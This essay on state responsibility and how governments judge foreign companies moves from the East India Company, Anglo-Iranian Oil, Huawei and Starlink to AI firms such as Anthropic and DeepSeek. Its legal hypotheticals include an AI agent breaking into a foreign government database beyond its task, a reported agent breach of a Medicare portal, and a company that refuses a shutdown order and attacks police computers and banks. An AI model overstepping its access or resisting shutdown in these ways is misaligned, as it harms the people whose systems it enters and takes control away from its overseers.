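The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 shows how Article 11 works. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' attack as Iran's act, although it found that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The continuing occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to keep the hostages.

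A state is responsible for its organs whether or not it can control them. The United Nations commentary on the articles on state responsibility notes that a federal state is responsible for its provinces even if its constitution gives the central government no power over them. However, a state would not be responsible for a company just because it had the power to command it.

For companies, much depends on what "control" means in Article 8. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for crimes by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and armed, only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. The court found that it did not. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test for organised armed groups, which requires only that a state have overall control of the group,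 by helping to plan its operations as well as paying for it. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, partly because it thought the test would make states responsible for acts too loosely connected to their own conduct.

The choice of test could matter a great deal for AI firms. Suppose A pays for half of the company's data centres, buys much of its output and has a retired general on its board. None of this gives A effective control of a particular cyberattack by the company. A lawyer for B would have a better argument under the overall control test, although the tribunal designed that test with armies in mind.

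### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be at fault for failing to stop private conduct. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of others.

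In an earlier case, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged farmland across the border in the United States. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter.

This duty generally requires reasonable effort, not success. How much a state must do depends on what it knew or should have known, and on what it could do. States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany and the Netherlands have said it does, while the United States and Britain have said there is not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule.

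### Three invented cases

Suppose first that A's president orders the company to shut down B's power grid, and it does. Under Article 8, the shutdown is A's act. B would struggle to prove the order, since A will keep it secret and the company can blame a malfunction. Suppose instead that A ordered the company only to map the grid, but the AI shut it down while doing so. A would probably still be responsible if the shutdown was incidental to the operation, but not if the company had clearly gone beyond it.

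Now suppose that nobody ordered a break-in. The company tells an AI agent to collect public health statistics, and the agent breaks into a government database in B to get them, much as an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The break-in is not A's act, because the company is neither an organ of A nor under A's control. If A's health ministry had been running the agent, the break-in would probably count as A's even if it violated the ministry's instructions, because Article 7 makes a state responsible when its organs exceed their authority.

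A might still have failed in its duty to prevent harm. That would be hard to show after the first accident of this kind, but after several, A could no longer claim it had no reason to expect another.

Finally, suppose A orders the company to shut down its AI. The company refuses, disables the police's computers and starts taking money from banks in B. A is not responsible under Article 8, because it no longer controls the company. If A has done everything it reasonably could, it has not broken its duty to prevent harm either. The company is more dangerous to B here than in the other two cases, but no state is legally responsible for the attack. A would become responsible under Article 11 if its ministers later made peace with the company and adopted its conduct as their own.

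The law produces a different odd result when a company has captured A's government. Anything the ministers sign is A's act under Article 4, even if the company wrote all of it. But the company's acts in its own name are not attributed to A, because Article 8 concerns states that control companies and does not mention the reverse.

### The exception for space

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, by contrast, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. Because of this rule, China could complain to the American government about the satellites of Starlink, an American company's internet service, without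 showing that the government had directed the company.

No treaty makes states automatically responsible for what their AI companies do. If one did, A would be responsible for the accidental break-in in B whether or not it should have foreseen it, and would have more reason to supervise the company beforehand. The rule would work badly when the company defies A, because B would then have a legal claim against a government that the same company was attacking and whose help B needed.

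### How far law and perception can diverge

Attribution concerns a particular past act, whereas a government's view of a company is mostly about what might happen next, so the two can differ completely. The United States restricted hundreds of Chinese firms because of what they might do for China's armed forces, and it did not need to attribute any wrongful act to China first. The prime minister can also hold the extension view about a company that has never harmed anyone. She can hold the separate-actor view even when A is legally responsible, for instance if a ministry's AI agent did something that nobody in A's government wanted.

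Most of her options don't depend on attribution. She can speed up B's own AI development, offer to help A, or try to win over the company, however a court would rule on responsibility. She can also close B's market to the company on suspicion alone, unless a trade agreement forbids it.

B would, however, need a legal justification to sabotage the company's data centres in A, and suspicion isn't one. B could plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act meant to avert a grave and imminent danger, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Courts rarely accept that plea, and it can't excuse aggression.

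## How did governments treat powerful foreign companies before AI?

Other governments have faced the prime minister's question about companies that sold textiles, oil, telephone equipment and satellite internet. They usually had to act before they knew whether the company or its home government was giving the orders, and some acted on both possibilities at once.

### The Mughal court and the East India Company

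In September 1695 the English pirate Henry Every captured the *Ganj-i-Sawai*, a huge trading ship belonging to the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb. It was carrying pilgrims home from Mecca to the Indian port of Surat, along with about 5.2 million rupees in gold and silver. The pirates searched it for a week and tortured people on board to find hidden valuables. Every did not work for the East India Company, the London firm that held the English monopoly on trade with India, but the Company's staff in Surat lived under the emperor's power.

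Aurangzeb ordered his officials to imprison the English and told an admiral to march on Bombay, which the Company ruled. *The Pirates of Malabar* (Biddulph, 1907) says there were 63 prisoners, who spent eleven months in irons. World History Encyclopedia's *Henry Every* says that some of them died and that the emperor also threatened the government in London.

The Mughal court had reasons to connect the Company, the Crown and the pirates. Charles II had leased Bombay to the Company in 1668 for £10 a year, as McCord notes, and the Company had fought a war against the empire from 1686 to 1690. Some earlier pirates had also had royal backing. Biddulph describes a 1635 voyage, licensed by Charles I, that robbed two Mughal vessels, one of which carried a pass from the Company. The Company had known nothing about the voyage and later sued its backers, but Mughal officials kept the Company's staff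 in prison until they paid full compensation.

Henry Every made the Company look worse by leaving a letter promising English captains that he would not harm them. The Mughal historian Khafi Khan also heard from a former captive that some of the pirates had boasted of avenging a 1689 attack on Bombay. *Pirates and pilgrims* (Kynn, 2021) uses a previously unstudied letter by the captured ship's captain to help explain why the Mughal court blamed the English and the Company so quickly.

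Mughal officials paid some attention to who the pirates were. In August 1691 the governor of Surat confined the English after pirates robbed a local merchant's ship. He released them in November because the pirates were supposedly Danes. *Notes on Piracy in Eastern Waters* (1926) concludes that the pirates were not Danes.

Itimad Khan, the governor in 1695, knew that pirates came from many countries and refused to hold the English alone responsible. His guards at the Company's trading post protected it from a crowd that wanted revenge. Officials in the same government therefore held both views, and the one who dealt with the Company directly was less suspicious of it.

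Aurangzeb stopped all European trade at Surat and told the Dutch, the French and the English to clear the seas of pirates, which did not require him to settle who was to blame. Sir John Gayer, who ran the Company's affairs from Bombay, had offered to escort the Red Sea fleet for 400,000 rupees a year. The emperor refused to pay, and Gayer sent the escorts anyway at the Company's expense. According to Wilson's *Piracy, Patronage & Political Economy* (2015), the embargo lasted until the Company agreed to protect Indian shipping.

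In London, this pressure gave the Company and the government a common purpose, although they were on bad terms. The Whigs, who held most of the high offices, had led a bribery inquiry against the Company and wanted to replace it with one they could regulate. But they also wanted the trade to continue. In July 1696, at the Company's request, the government offered £500 for Every's capture, and the Company added 4,000 rupees, as *Notes on Piracy in Eastern Waters* records.

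Four leading Whigs also secretly financed an expedition by Captain William Kidd to hunt the pirates and take their loot. In 1697 Kidd instead lay in wait for the Red Sea fleet, fled from its English escort, and later captured a rich merchant ship bound for Surat. A Mughal official who suspected that the English state was behind the pirates would have seen this as confirmation, although Kidd's backers had sent him to hunt pirates. Live History India's *The Real Thugs of Inglistan* reports that Aurangzeb afterwards secured compensation and made the Europeans sign an agreement to answer for acts of piracy.

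### Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company

Iran knew that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had ties to the British government, which had bought 51 percent of it in 1914 to secure fuel for the navy. The British Treasury had promised not to interfere in the company's ordinary business, but Iranians had little reason to trust that promise from a majority owner.

In the spring of 1951 Iran's parliament nationalised the oil industry, and Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign for it, became prime minister. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice on 26 May. A month later Iran's foreign minister, Kazemi (1951), replied in *Communication from the Minister of Foreign Affairs of Iran* that the dispute was with a private company, legally "no different from a single British national". He argued that Britain's large shareholding did not change this, so Britain had no standing to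 sue.

Yet Kazemi also accused Britain of sending two cruisers to intimidate Iran on the company's behalf. He complained that the company would not disclose how much oil it sold to the British navy, or at what price. And he contrasted the £28 million in tax that Britain received from the company for 1948 with the £1.4 million that Iran received.

These positions are compatible, because a government can send warships to protect a company that is legally separate from it. But they also show why a government's statements are an unreliable guide to its beliefs, since Iran stressed the company's independence in court, the one place where doing so could win the case. According to the U.S. State Department, when the hearings opened in June 1952, Mosaddegh made moral and political arguments, and a Belgian law professor argued that the court lacked jurisdiction.

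Britain could take up the cause of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which its request to the International Court of Justice called "their national", but the court could rule only if Iran had consented. The court's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952) interprets that consent as covering only disputes over treaties that Iran had accepted after September 1932. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 oil concession was both a contract between Iran and the company and, because the League of Nations had mediated it, a treaty between Iran and Britain.

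On 22 July 1952 the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), the court found that Britain was not a party to the contract between Iran and the company, and that the contract created no link between the two governments. Iran's rights and obligations under the contract were toward the company, not Britain. The court's British president, Arnold McNair, voted with the majority.

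The ruling did little to separate the company from Britain in practice. In the summer of 1951, Iran had already agreed to negotiate with the British government acting on the company's behalf. That October, the American delegate to the UN Security Council, Warren Austin, treated the matter as a dispute between nations. Britain also organised a boycott of Iranian oil. *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* (Norouzi, 2025) describes how the company made up for the lost oil by producing more at its refineries elsewhere. In August 1953, the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow Mosaddegh, although the US government was mainly worried about communism.

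Before nationalisation, the company had exasperated some British officials by resisting an equal split of profits with Iran. Nationalisation brought the company and the British government closer together, but in the 1954 settlement the company lost its monopoly and kept only 40 percent of a new consortium. American companies received another 40 percent.

Whether Britain would protect the company mattered more to Iran than whether Britain directed the company or the company directed Britain. Even if Britain wasn't responsible for the company's stinginess, it had reason to defend the company once fuel, tax revenue and prestige were at stake.

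### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, has no declared state shareholder. Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded it in 1987, and the company says its employees own it. Formally, a trade union committee holds nearly all the shares. In 2019 the scholars Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that if this union worked like other Chinese unions, which answer to the Communist Party, the state might in effect own the company. Huawei rejected their argument.

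In October 2012 the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives advised American companies to avoid equipment from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. The committee's public report contained no proof that Huawei had spied for the Chinese government. The committee relied on Huawei's failure to explain its relations with the Communist Party and the Chinese state, and on the committee's own judgement that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse such companies.

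Later bans depended even more on what China could make Huawei do. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In August 2018 Australia, without naming Huawei, barred from its 5G networks any supplier likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government. Ren said he would rather close the company than harm its customers. This could not much reassure the Australians, who doubted he would be free to keep his word.

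Britain knew more than most countries about Huawei's equipment. Since 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, which Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw, had been examining it for weaknesses. The centre's overseers reported in 2019 that the company's software was badly engineered, but British cyber security officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. In January 2020 the government limited Huawei to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network.

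Six months later, Britain told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The official reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to find other chips, which would make its products harder to vet. Britain had changed its policy much more than its stated view of Huawei's ties to Beijing.

Germany held out until 2024, when it agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. Spain was still buying Huawei equipment to store police wiretaps in 2025. All these governments had access to the same Chinese laws, so their differences probably owed more to how much Huawei equipment they already had, how much they traded with China and how much they minded annoying Washington.

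China's behaviour strengthened the view that Huawei was an extension of the Chinese state. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief and the founder's daughter, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later tried both for spying. China denied any connection, but it let them leave within hours of Meng's release in September 2021. She flew home on a plane chartered by the Chinese government.

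After this episode it was hard to argue that Huawei was just another business to Beijing, although a state may protect a company it does not command, as Britain had done in Iran. President Trump gave China similar grounds for suspicion when he said, soon after the arrest, that he might intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal.

It is hard to measure whether foreign pressure tied Huawei closer to Beijing. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from foreign chip factories that used American technology. Huawei then sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to buyers including a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. City investment funds also backed several chip firms linked to Huawei. The government grants Huawei reported rose to about 6.5 billion yuan in 2022, only about 1 percent of its revenue.

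However, the Chinese government was tightening its control over private business in general during these years, including companies such as Alibaba that Washington had not cut off. The sanctions probably made Huawei more dependent on the state, but there is much less evidence that they made it more obedient. Huawei's critics had already argued that it was never free to refuse the state's demands.

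### Starlink

Foreign governments have dealt with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, by complaining to Washington, threatening the satellites and negotiating with Musk himself.

In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. It cited the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their private companies do in space. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision, but did not dispute that it was responsible for SpaceX's satellites.

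Chinese military writers were more concerned about war than about collisions. In April 2022, researchers at an institute of the armed forces called Starlink a military threat and recommended developing ways to disable or destroy its satellites. The next month, the armed forces' newspaper warned that the United States was militarising the system. Both had some evidence for their concern, since Starlink was keeping Ukrainian troops connected after Russia's invasion and SpaceX already worked for the Pentagon. In 2025, the Associated Press found dozens of Chinese papers on how to counter the system. Such papers show what military researchers worry about, but they are only indirect evidence of what their government has decided.

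China also approached Musk as an independent decision-maker. He told the Financial Times in October 2022 that Beijing had asked him for assurances that he would not sell Starlink in China. Beijing had some leverage over him because his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai. A government can reasonably take both approaches if it thinks Musk decides where to sell the service in peacetime and the Pentagon could use it in a war.

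Russia also blamed both the company and its home government. In May 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said that the Pentagon had delivered Starlink equipment to Ukrainian forces and that Musk would have to answer for it. That October the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites might become legitimate targets for retaliation. His argument hardly depends on who controls the company, because the laws of war judge an object largely by its use. A satellite that helps an army aim its guns may be a target whoever owns it.

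Friendlier governments worried about Musk himself. In September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack by naval drones. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, but he has also cited American sanctions on Crimea, so the refusal was not purely his own policy. In Taiwan, officials had to consider how Musk's business in China might influence him during a Chinese attack. In 2023 the island's largest telecoms company signed an agreement with OneWeb, a European-owned competitor.

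By 2025, worries about Musk were harder to separate from worries about Washington, because he was working for President Trump. In February, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink service to get a minerals deal. Musk denied this. In March, the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that Poland, which pays for much of that service, would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk insulted him online, and the American secretary of state took Musk's side. The Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a Starlink contract worth about 100 million Canadian dollars in retaliation for the American government's tariffs.

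Foreign hostility probably explains little of SpaceX's closeness to the American government. According to Reuters, the company signed a $1.8 billion contract in 2021 to build a network of spy satellites, before the war in Ukraine and the Chinese military papers. The war then gave the Pentagon another reason to buy its services. But SpaceX does not simply obey the government. When Trump threatened its contracts in June 2025, Musk announced that he would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then reversed the decision within hours.

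### Comparing the cases

| Firm | Visible ties to its state | View that the foreign response implied | Effect on firm and state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East India Company | Royal lease of Bombay, and earlier royal licences for pirates | Mostly extension, though the governor of Surat disagreed | Cooperation against pirates, despite their quarrel in London |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil Company | State owned 51 percent | Separate in court, extension in diplomacy | Together |
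| Huawei | Duty to assist intelligence work, unclear ownership | Mostly extension, with wide differences among American allies | Probably together |
| Starlink | Military contracts, American responsibility for its satellites | Both, depending on the matter | Together, but mainly for other reasons |

Foreign governments often put pressure on whoever they could reach. Aurangzeb could not arrest Every or the king of England, so he arrested the Company's clerks. China had little leverage over the Pentagon but some over the owner of a car factory in Shanghai. A government's treatment of a company may therefore be better evidence of whom the government can pressure than of what it believes. This caveat applies to the table's third column.

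None of the four cases shows a foreign government helping a firm's home state control it. The Mughal case comes closest, because Emperor Aurangzeb, the Company and the English government all ended up working against the same danger, but that danger was pirates rather than the Company. Aurangzeb did not ask London to restrain the Company, which had its own reasons to want the pirates gone.

These four cases are also unrepresentative, because the companies are well known only because they were at the centre of serious disputes. A fair comparison would include the many foreign companies that caused none. It would also separate the effect of foreign pressure from everything else that drew each company and its home state together, which is already difficult for Huawei and SpaceX alone.

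None of these firms could overpower its own state. The East India Company came closest. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men. Yet Parliament had regulated it since 1773, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories without having to fight it. When a foreign government complained to London, Beijing or Washington about one of these companies, the government there could have made the company stop, with enough effort.

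## How do rival governments view each other's AI firms?

Chinese officers were studying the military significance of a Western company's AI years before ChatGPT existed. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, belonged to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted that nobody should use its technology for military purposes.

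The Chinese armed forces treated AlphaGo's Go matches as militarily significant. Elsa Kania reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that they held high-level seminars on AlphaGo. Military thinkers concluded that AI could handle analysis and strategy as complex as war requires, and some expected combat to become too fast for human commanders to follow. One commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander, according to Kania's longer study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017).

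This came from a fear of the American armed forces. China's military had fallen behind when information technology changed warfare, and Kania found that it feared a second "generational gap". She also warned against assuming that its leaders agreed with one another. They had no formal AI strategy at the time, and technical officers probably viewed AI differently than commanders did.

Kania read widely but did not quantify AlphaGo's effect on Chinese military writing. Xiao did so in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, using a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much the Chinese military would have published on AI if AlphaGo had never played. The estimate is built from cases that moved in step with the military's AI publishing before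 AlphaGo played. Actual publications rose significantly above the estimate. Xiao calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

The method cannot easily separate AlphaGo's effect from that of other events that may have prompted officers to write about AI in the same months. The Pentagon was promoting its own plans for military AI, which Chinese researchers followed closely, and in July 2017 Beijing published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

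Xiao also read what the officers wrote and concluded that they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities", in a passage that Patell and Guest quote. But an officer could write this way because of either of two beliefs. He might think that Washington could order Google to put its researchers to work on weapons. Or he might take AlphaGo as a sign of what Americans in general could now build, much as someone impressed by a country's airliners might expect it to build good bombers. Only the first belief is the extension view. The officers counted a London laboratory's program as American power, which suggests they were thinking more about who owned the laboratory than about who could give it orders.

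China's censors may have been more worried about Google than about Washington. They forbade websites to show the Wuzhen matches live. Kania suggests the reason could have been Google itself, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and cyber espionage and was now making overtures about returning.

### Anthropic, Mythos and the NSA

Anthropic's Mythos model can break into computers. In one assessment, it wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Chinese officials feared someone could turn the model into an offensive weapon against their country. The officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access to it for normal purposes.

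These complaints seem inconsistent. Governments don't expect a rival's missile factory to sell to them, so officials who expect Anthropic to sell them Mythos are thinking of it as a business, even if they also expect American spies to use Mythos against them.

Some evidence supported the fear that spies would use Mythos. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model.

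Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* points out that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off as a supplier only months earlier. A suspicious reader in Beijing could conclude that the quarrel was for show, though it is more likely that one part of a large department wanted the model badly enough to work around another part's decision.

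If the report is right, the American government can use Mythos for at least some attacks, as the extension view claims. But an agency that needs the company's engineers on site to get the most out of a model may lose much of the model's usefulness if they leave. Chinese planners would therefore learn more from finding out whether the NSA could run Mythos without the engineers than from knowing they were there.

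Anthropic has also taken America's side without any known order. In 2025, citing US national security concerns, it blocked its services from companies more than half Chinese-owned, even if they operate outside China. Anthropic explained that Chinese law could compel such firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so it was applying the extension view to its own customers. The ban does not seem to have worked well. Bloomberg notes that Chinese companies apparently kept using Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of gaining access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba has not responded.

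A month after the ban, Anthropic's chief executive published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). A foreign official who read it could treat the company's power as American without evidence that Washington could command it, because a firm that shares its government's aims makes its power available without being told to. The official would find it harder to guess what happens when the firm and the government disagree.

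Anthropic and the US government did disagree in early 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and Chinese commentators interpreted the dispute in different ways. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes one who thought the company was worried about dangerous capabilities spreading and was not particularly hostile to any nation. He observed that it "draws red lines in both directions", since it criticised Chinese firms for copying its models and also refused to give the US military blanket permission. The state-affiliated outlet 澎湃 presented the dispute mainly as Silicon Valley against Washington.

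Other commentators thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. They argued that American companies describe their technology as vital to national security in order to seem important, and that this strengthens the government's claim to control it. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* gives their example, Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In their view, Anthropic was separate from the state at first and became an extension of it through its own rhetoric.

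Liang and Hu (2026), writing in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, instead describe Anthropic as influencing the government. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, they complain about a policy paper from May in which Anthropic urged Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Weeks later, Anthropic was in trouble with the government. Amodei published a long essay on AI policy on 11 June, and the next day the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

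Chinese writers have had ample evidence of friction between Anthropic and its government, but political analysts in Beijing may not give it much weight. Zhang thinks these analysts follow the same American blogs, papers and quarrels as anyone else but search them for a coordinated plot against China, and so tend to miss both sincere conviction and infighting. This is close to the error Jervis described in 1968, of seeing other governments as more centralised than they are. Zhang describes telling a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance in the AI world that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation. Her account rests on reading and conversation, so it doesn't show how common this way of reading is.

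### "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease"

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published an essay titled *Anthropic得了美国病*. According to Bloomberg, the account often signals official thinking. The essay came out shortly before expected talks on AI and a visit by Xi Jinping to the United States. Its unnamed author moves between the two views without appearing to notice.

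The essay opens by portraying Anthropic as out of control. China's industry ministry had recently accused Claude Code, the company's programming tool, of sending users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. The essay also cites complaints from programmers, one of whom noticed in January that the tool was contacting a website every few seconds. It objects to an option that lets Claude Code act without asking permission. Users have to choose that option, whose name includes the word "dangerously", but a later automatic mode, in which the software itself judges which actions are safe, became the default on 14 August.

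Some of what Chinese officials call a back door may have been Anthropic's way of enforcing its ban on Chinese-controlled customers. The company has to identify those customers to exclude them, and software that quietly does this is hard to tell from spyware. The essay demands that Washington make Anthropic disclose the purpose, scope and rules of its "identification mechanism", which suggests that the author had this in mind.

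He then writes that the American government should have been the firmest guardian of safety but kept giving way. An executive order on testing new models originally gave officials access 90 days before release, but the final version cut this to 30 days and made participation voluntary. He is criticizing a host state for failing to restrain a separate company. He leaves out that in June the same government had made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its two strongest models.

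The author then portrays Anthropic as a partner in American power. He cites an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies control the supply of chips and use AI to gain military superiority, as well as the Pentagon's use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. He concludes that American proposals for AI controls would have China accept an order that American companies helped to define.

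There is also slight evidence of capture here. The author says that after falling out with the Pentagon, Anthropic turned from serving the government to shaping its rules. It spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI. He says the company is both regulated and helps decide which models count as dangerous. This evidence falls well short of showing that Anthropic controls the government, which was fighting the company in court at the time.

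The three pictures are easier to reconcile if we separate whether Washington could restrain Anthropic from whether it would. The author wants the American government to investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before any serious talks, which makes sense only if he thinks it can. He complains that it doesn't want to, because a strong Anthropic serves American dominance. If a government could restrain its company but prefers to benefit from it, foreigners have most of the same reasons for alarm as they would if it controlled the company directly.

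Yet the essay also says that capabilities that could cause serious damage "can be jointly tested and jointly limited", as long as nobody secretly interferes with ordinary research and business. Someone who strictly held the extension view would see little point in asking the United States to help limit its own weapon, except as arms control. But the proposal also covers Chinese models, and the author may mean it only as arms control.

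### How Americans describe Chinese AI firms

Americans tend to be surer than this about whose side Chinese companies are on. An article in Lawfare, an American law and national security publication, objects even to proposals for sanctions on particular firms, because they treat those firms as independent actors that choose to break rules. A company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public has to document where its training data came from, pass tests covering 31 kinds of risk, and file a plan for what its model does after producing forbidden output. Every firm the sanctions would hit has already met these state requirements.

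The filing rules are good evidence that Beijing can keep a model off the market and decide what it may output. DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu broke off a passage about communism in his blog post, telling readers he was worried about the censors. But passing a content test doesn't make a company a tool of foreign policy. Washington worries mostly about Beijing's power to direct firms, and the filing rules only show that it can stop them.

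There is less evidence that the Chinese government directs DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* collects its China specialists' findings on the company as of 2025. DeepSeek's app sent data to servers in China, although the company denied this, and its models censored topics that the Communist Party dislikes. Its home city of Hangzhou and the surrounding province had supported technology firms for decades, and in 2019 the province began a scheme that extended party and state control over supply chains. These findings show that the government has ways to influence DeepSeek and an interest in its success. But local support does not show who chooses the company's research, since American states also try to attract technology companies.

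In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The official spoke anonymously, and outsiders have had little chance to examine the evidence. Even if the claim is true, DeepSeek's willing cooperation would be much like Anthropic's reported relationship with the NSA.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to do this whether or not its government asks it to. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which is evidence that the government shields these companies but not that it directs them.

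In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees worried that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and good, and that removing them later would take years. Some American analysts therefore distinguish between the Communist Party using Chinese AI directly and foreigners coming to depend on it. Dependence would give Beijing leverage even if no official had planned it.

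Beijing's leverage depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek's app sends data to China, where the government can ask for it. A model that Airbnb has downloaded to its own computers sends no data to China unless someone has arranged for it to, and Beijing can't switch it off. Airbnb still risks getting a model with hidden flaws or political bias, and losing access to future versions. The committee chairs' remedy, barring Chinese models from federal contract work, doesn't distinguish between companies that obey Beijing and those that act independently.

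American suspicion of Chinese AI companies has a firmer legal basis than Chinese suspicion of American ones, because China's intelligence law obliges companies to help the government and its courts offer them little protection. Unlike Anthropic, no Chinese AI company has publicly refused its own country's armed forces anything. But a company might stay silent because it agrees with its government or because it is afraid to disagree, and American officials can't easily tell which.

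### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing arm of the American retailer. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two analysts at the British defence think tank, calls this the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure and says it is highly likely that Iran targeted the sites deliberately.

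A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged that morning, but accounts of the cause differ. Iran has since claimed another attack there.

| Site | Damage | Iranian claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two data centres in the UAE, 1 March | Direct drone hits, with wide disruption to services | The attacks would show how such sites supported enemy forces |
| One data centre in Bahrain, 1 March | Debris from a nearby strike, according to RUSI; a hit, according to Kahn | Deliberate attack, for the same reason |
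| Amazon's Bahrain cloud region, announced 21 July | None confirmed in The New Arab's account | Strike on the "digital eye" of US Central Command |

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the role Amazon's data centres played in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Taken literally, this means Iran bombed the site partly to find out whether it was a military target. The attack was unlikely to reveal this, because cloud customers can move their computing between regions. An outsider watching American operations might notice no change even if the site had been important.

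RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites it hit. Amazon doesn't publish lists of its clients or say where it keeps their data. But Iran could know that Amazon shared a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and that it had long worked for the Israeli military. News organisations also reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's computers, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the attack on Iran. Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but that can have made little difference to Iran. It is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

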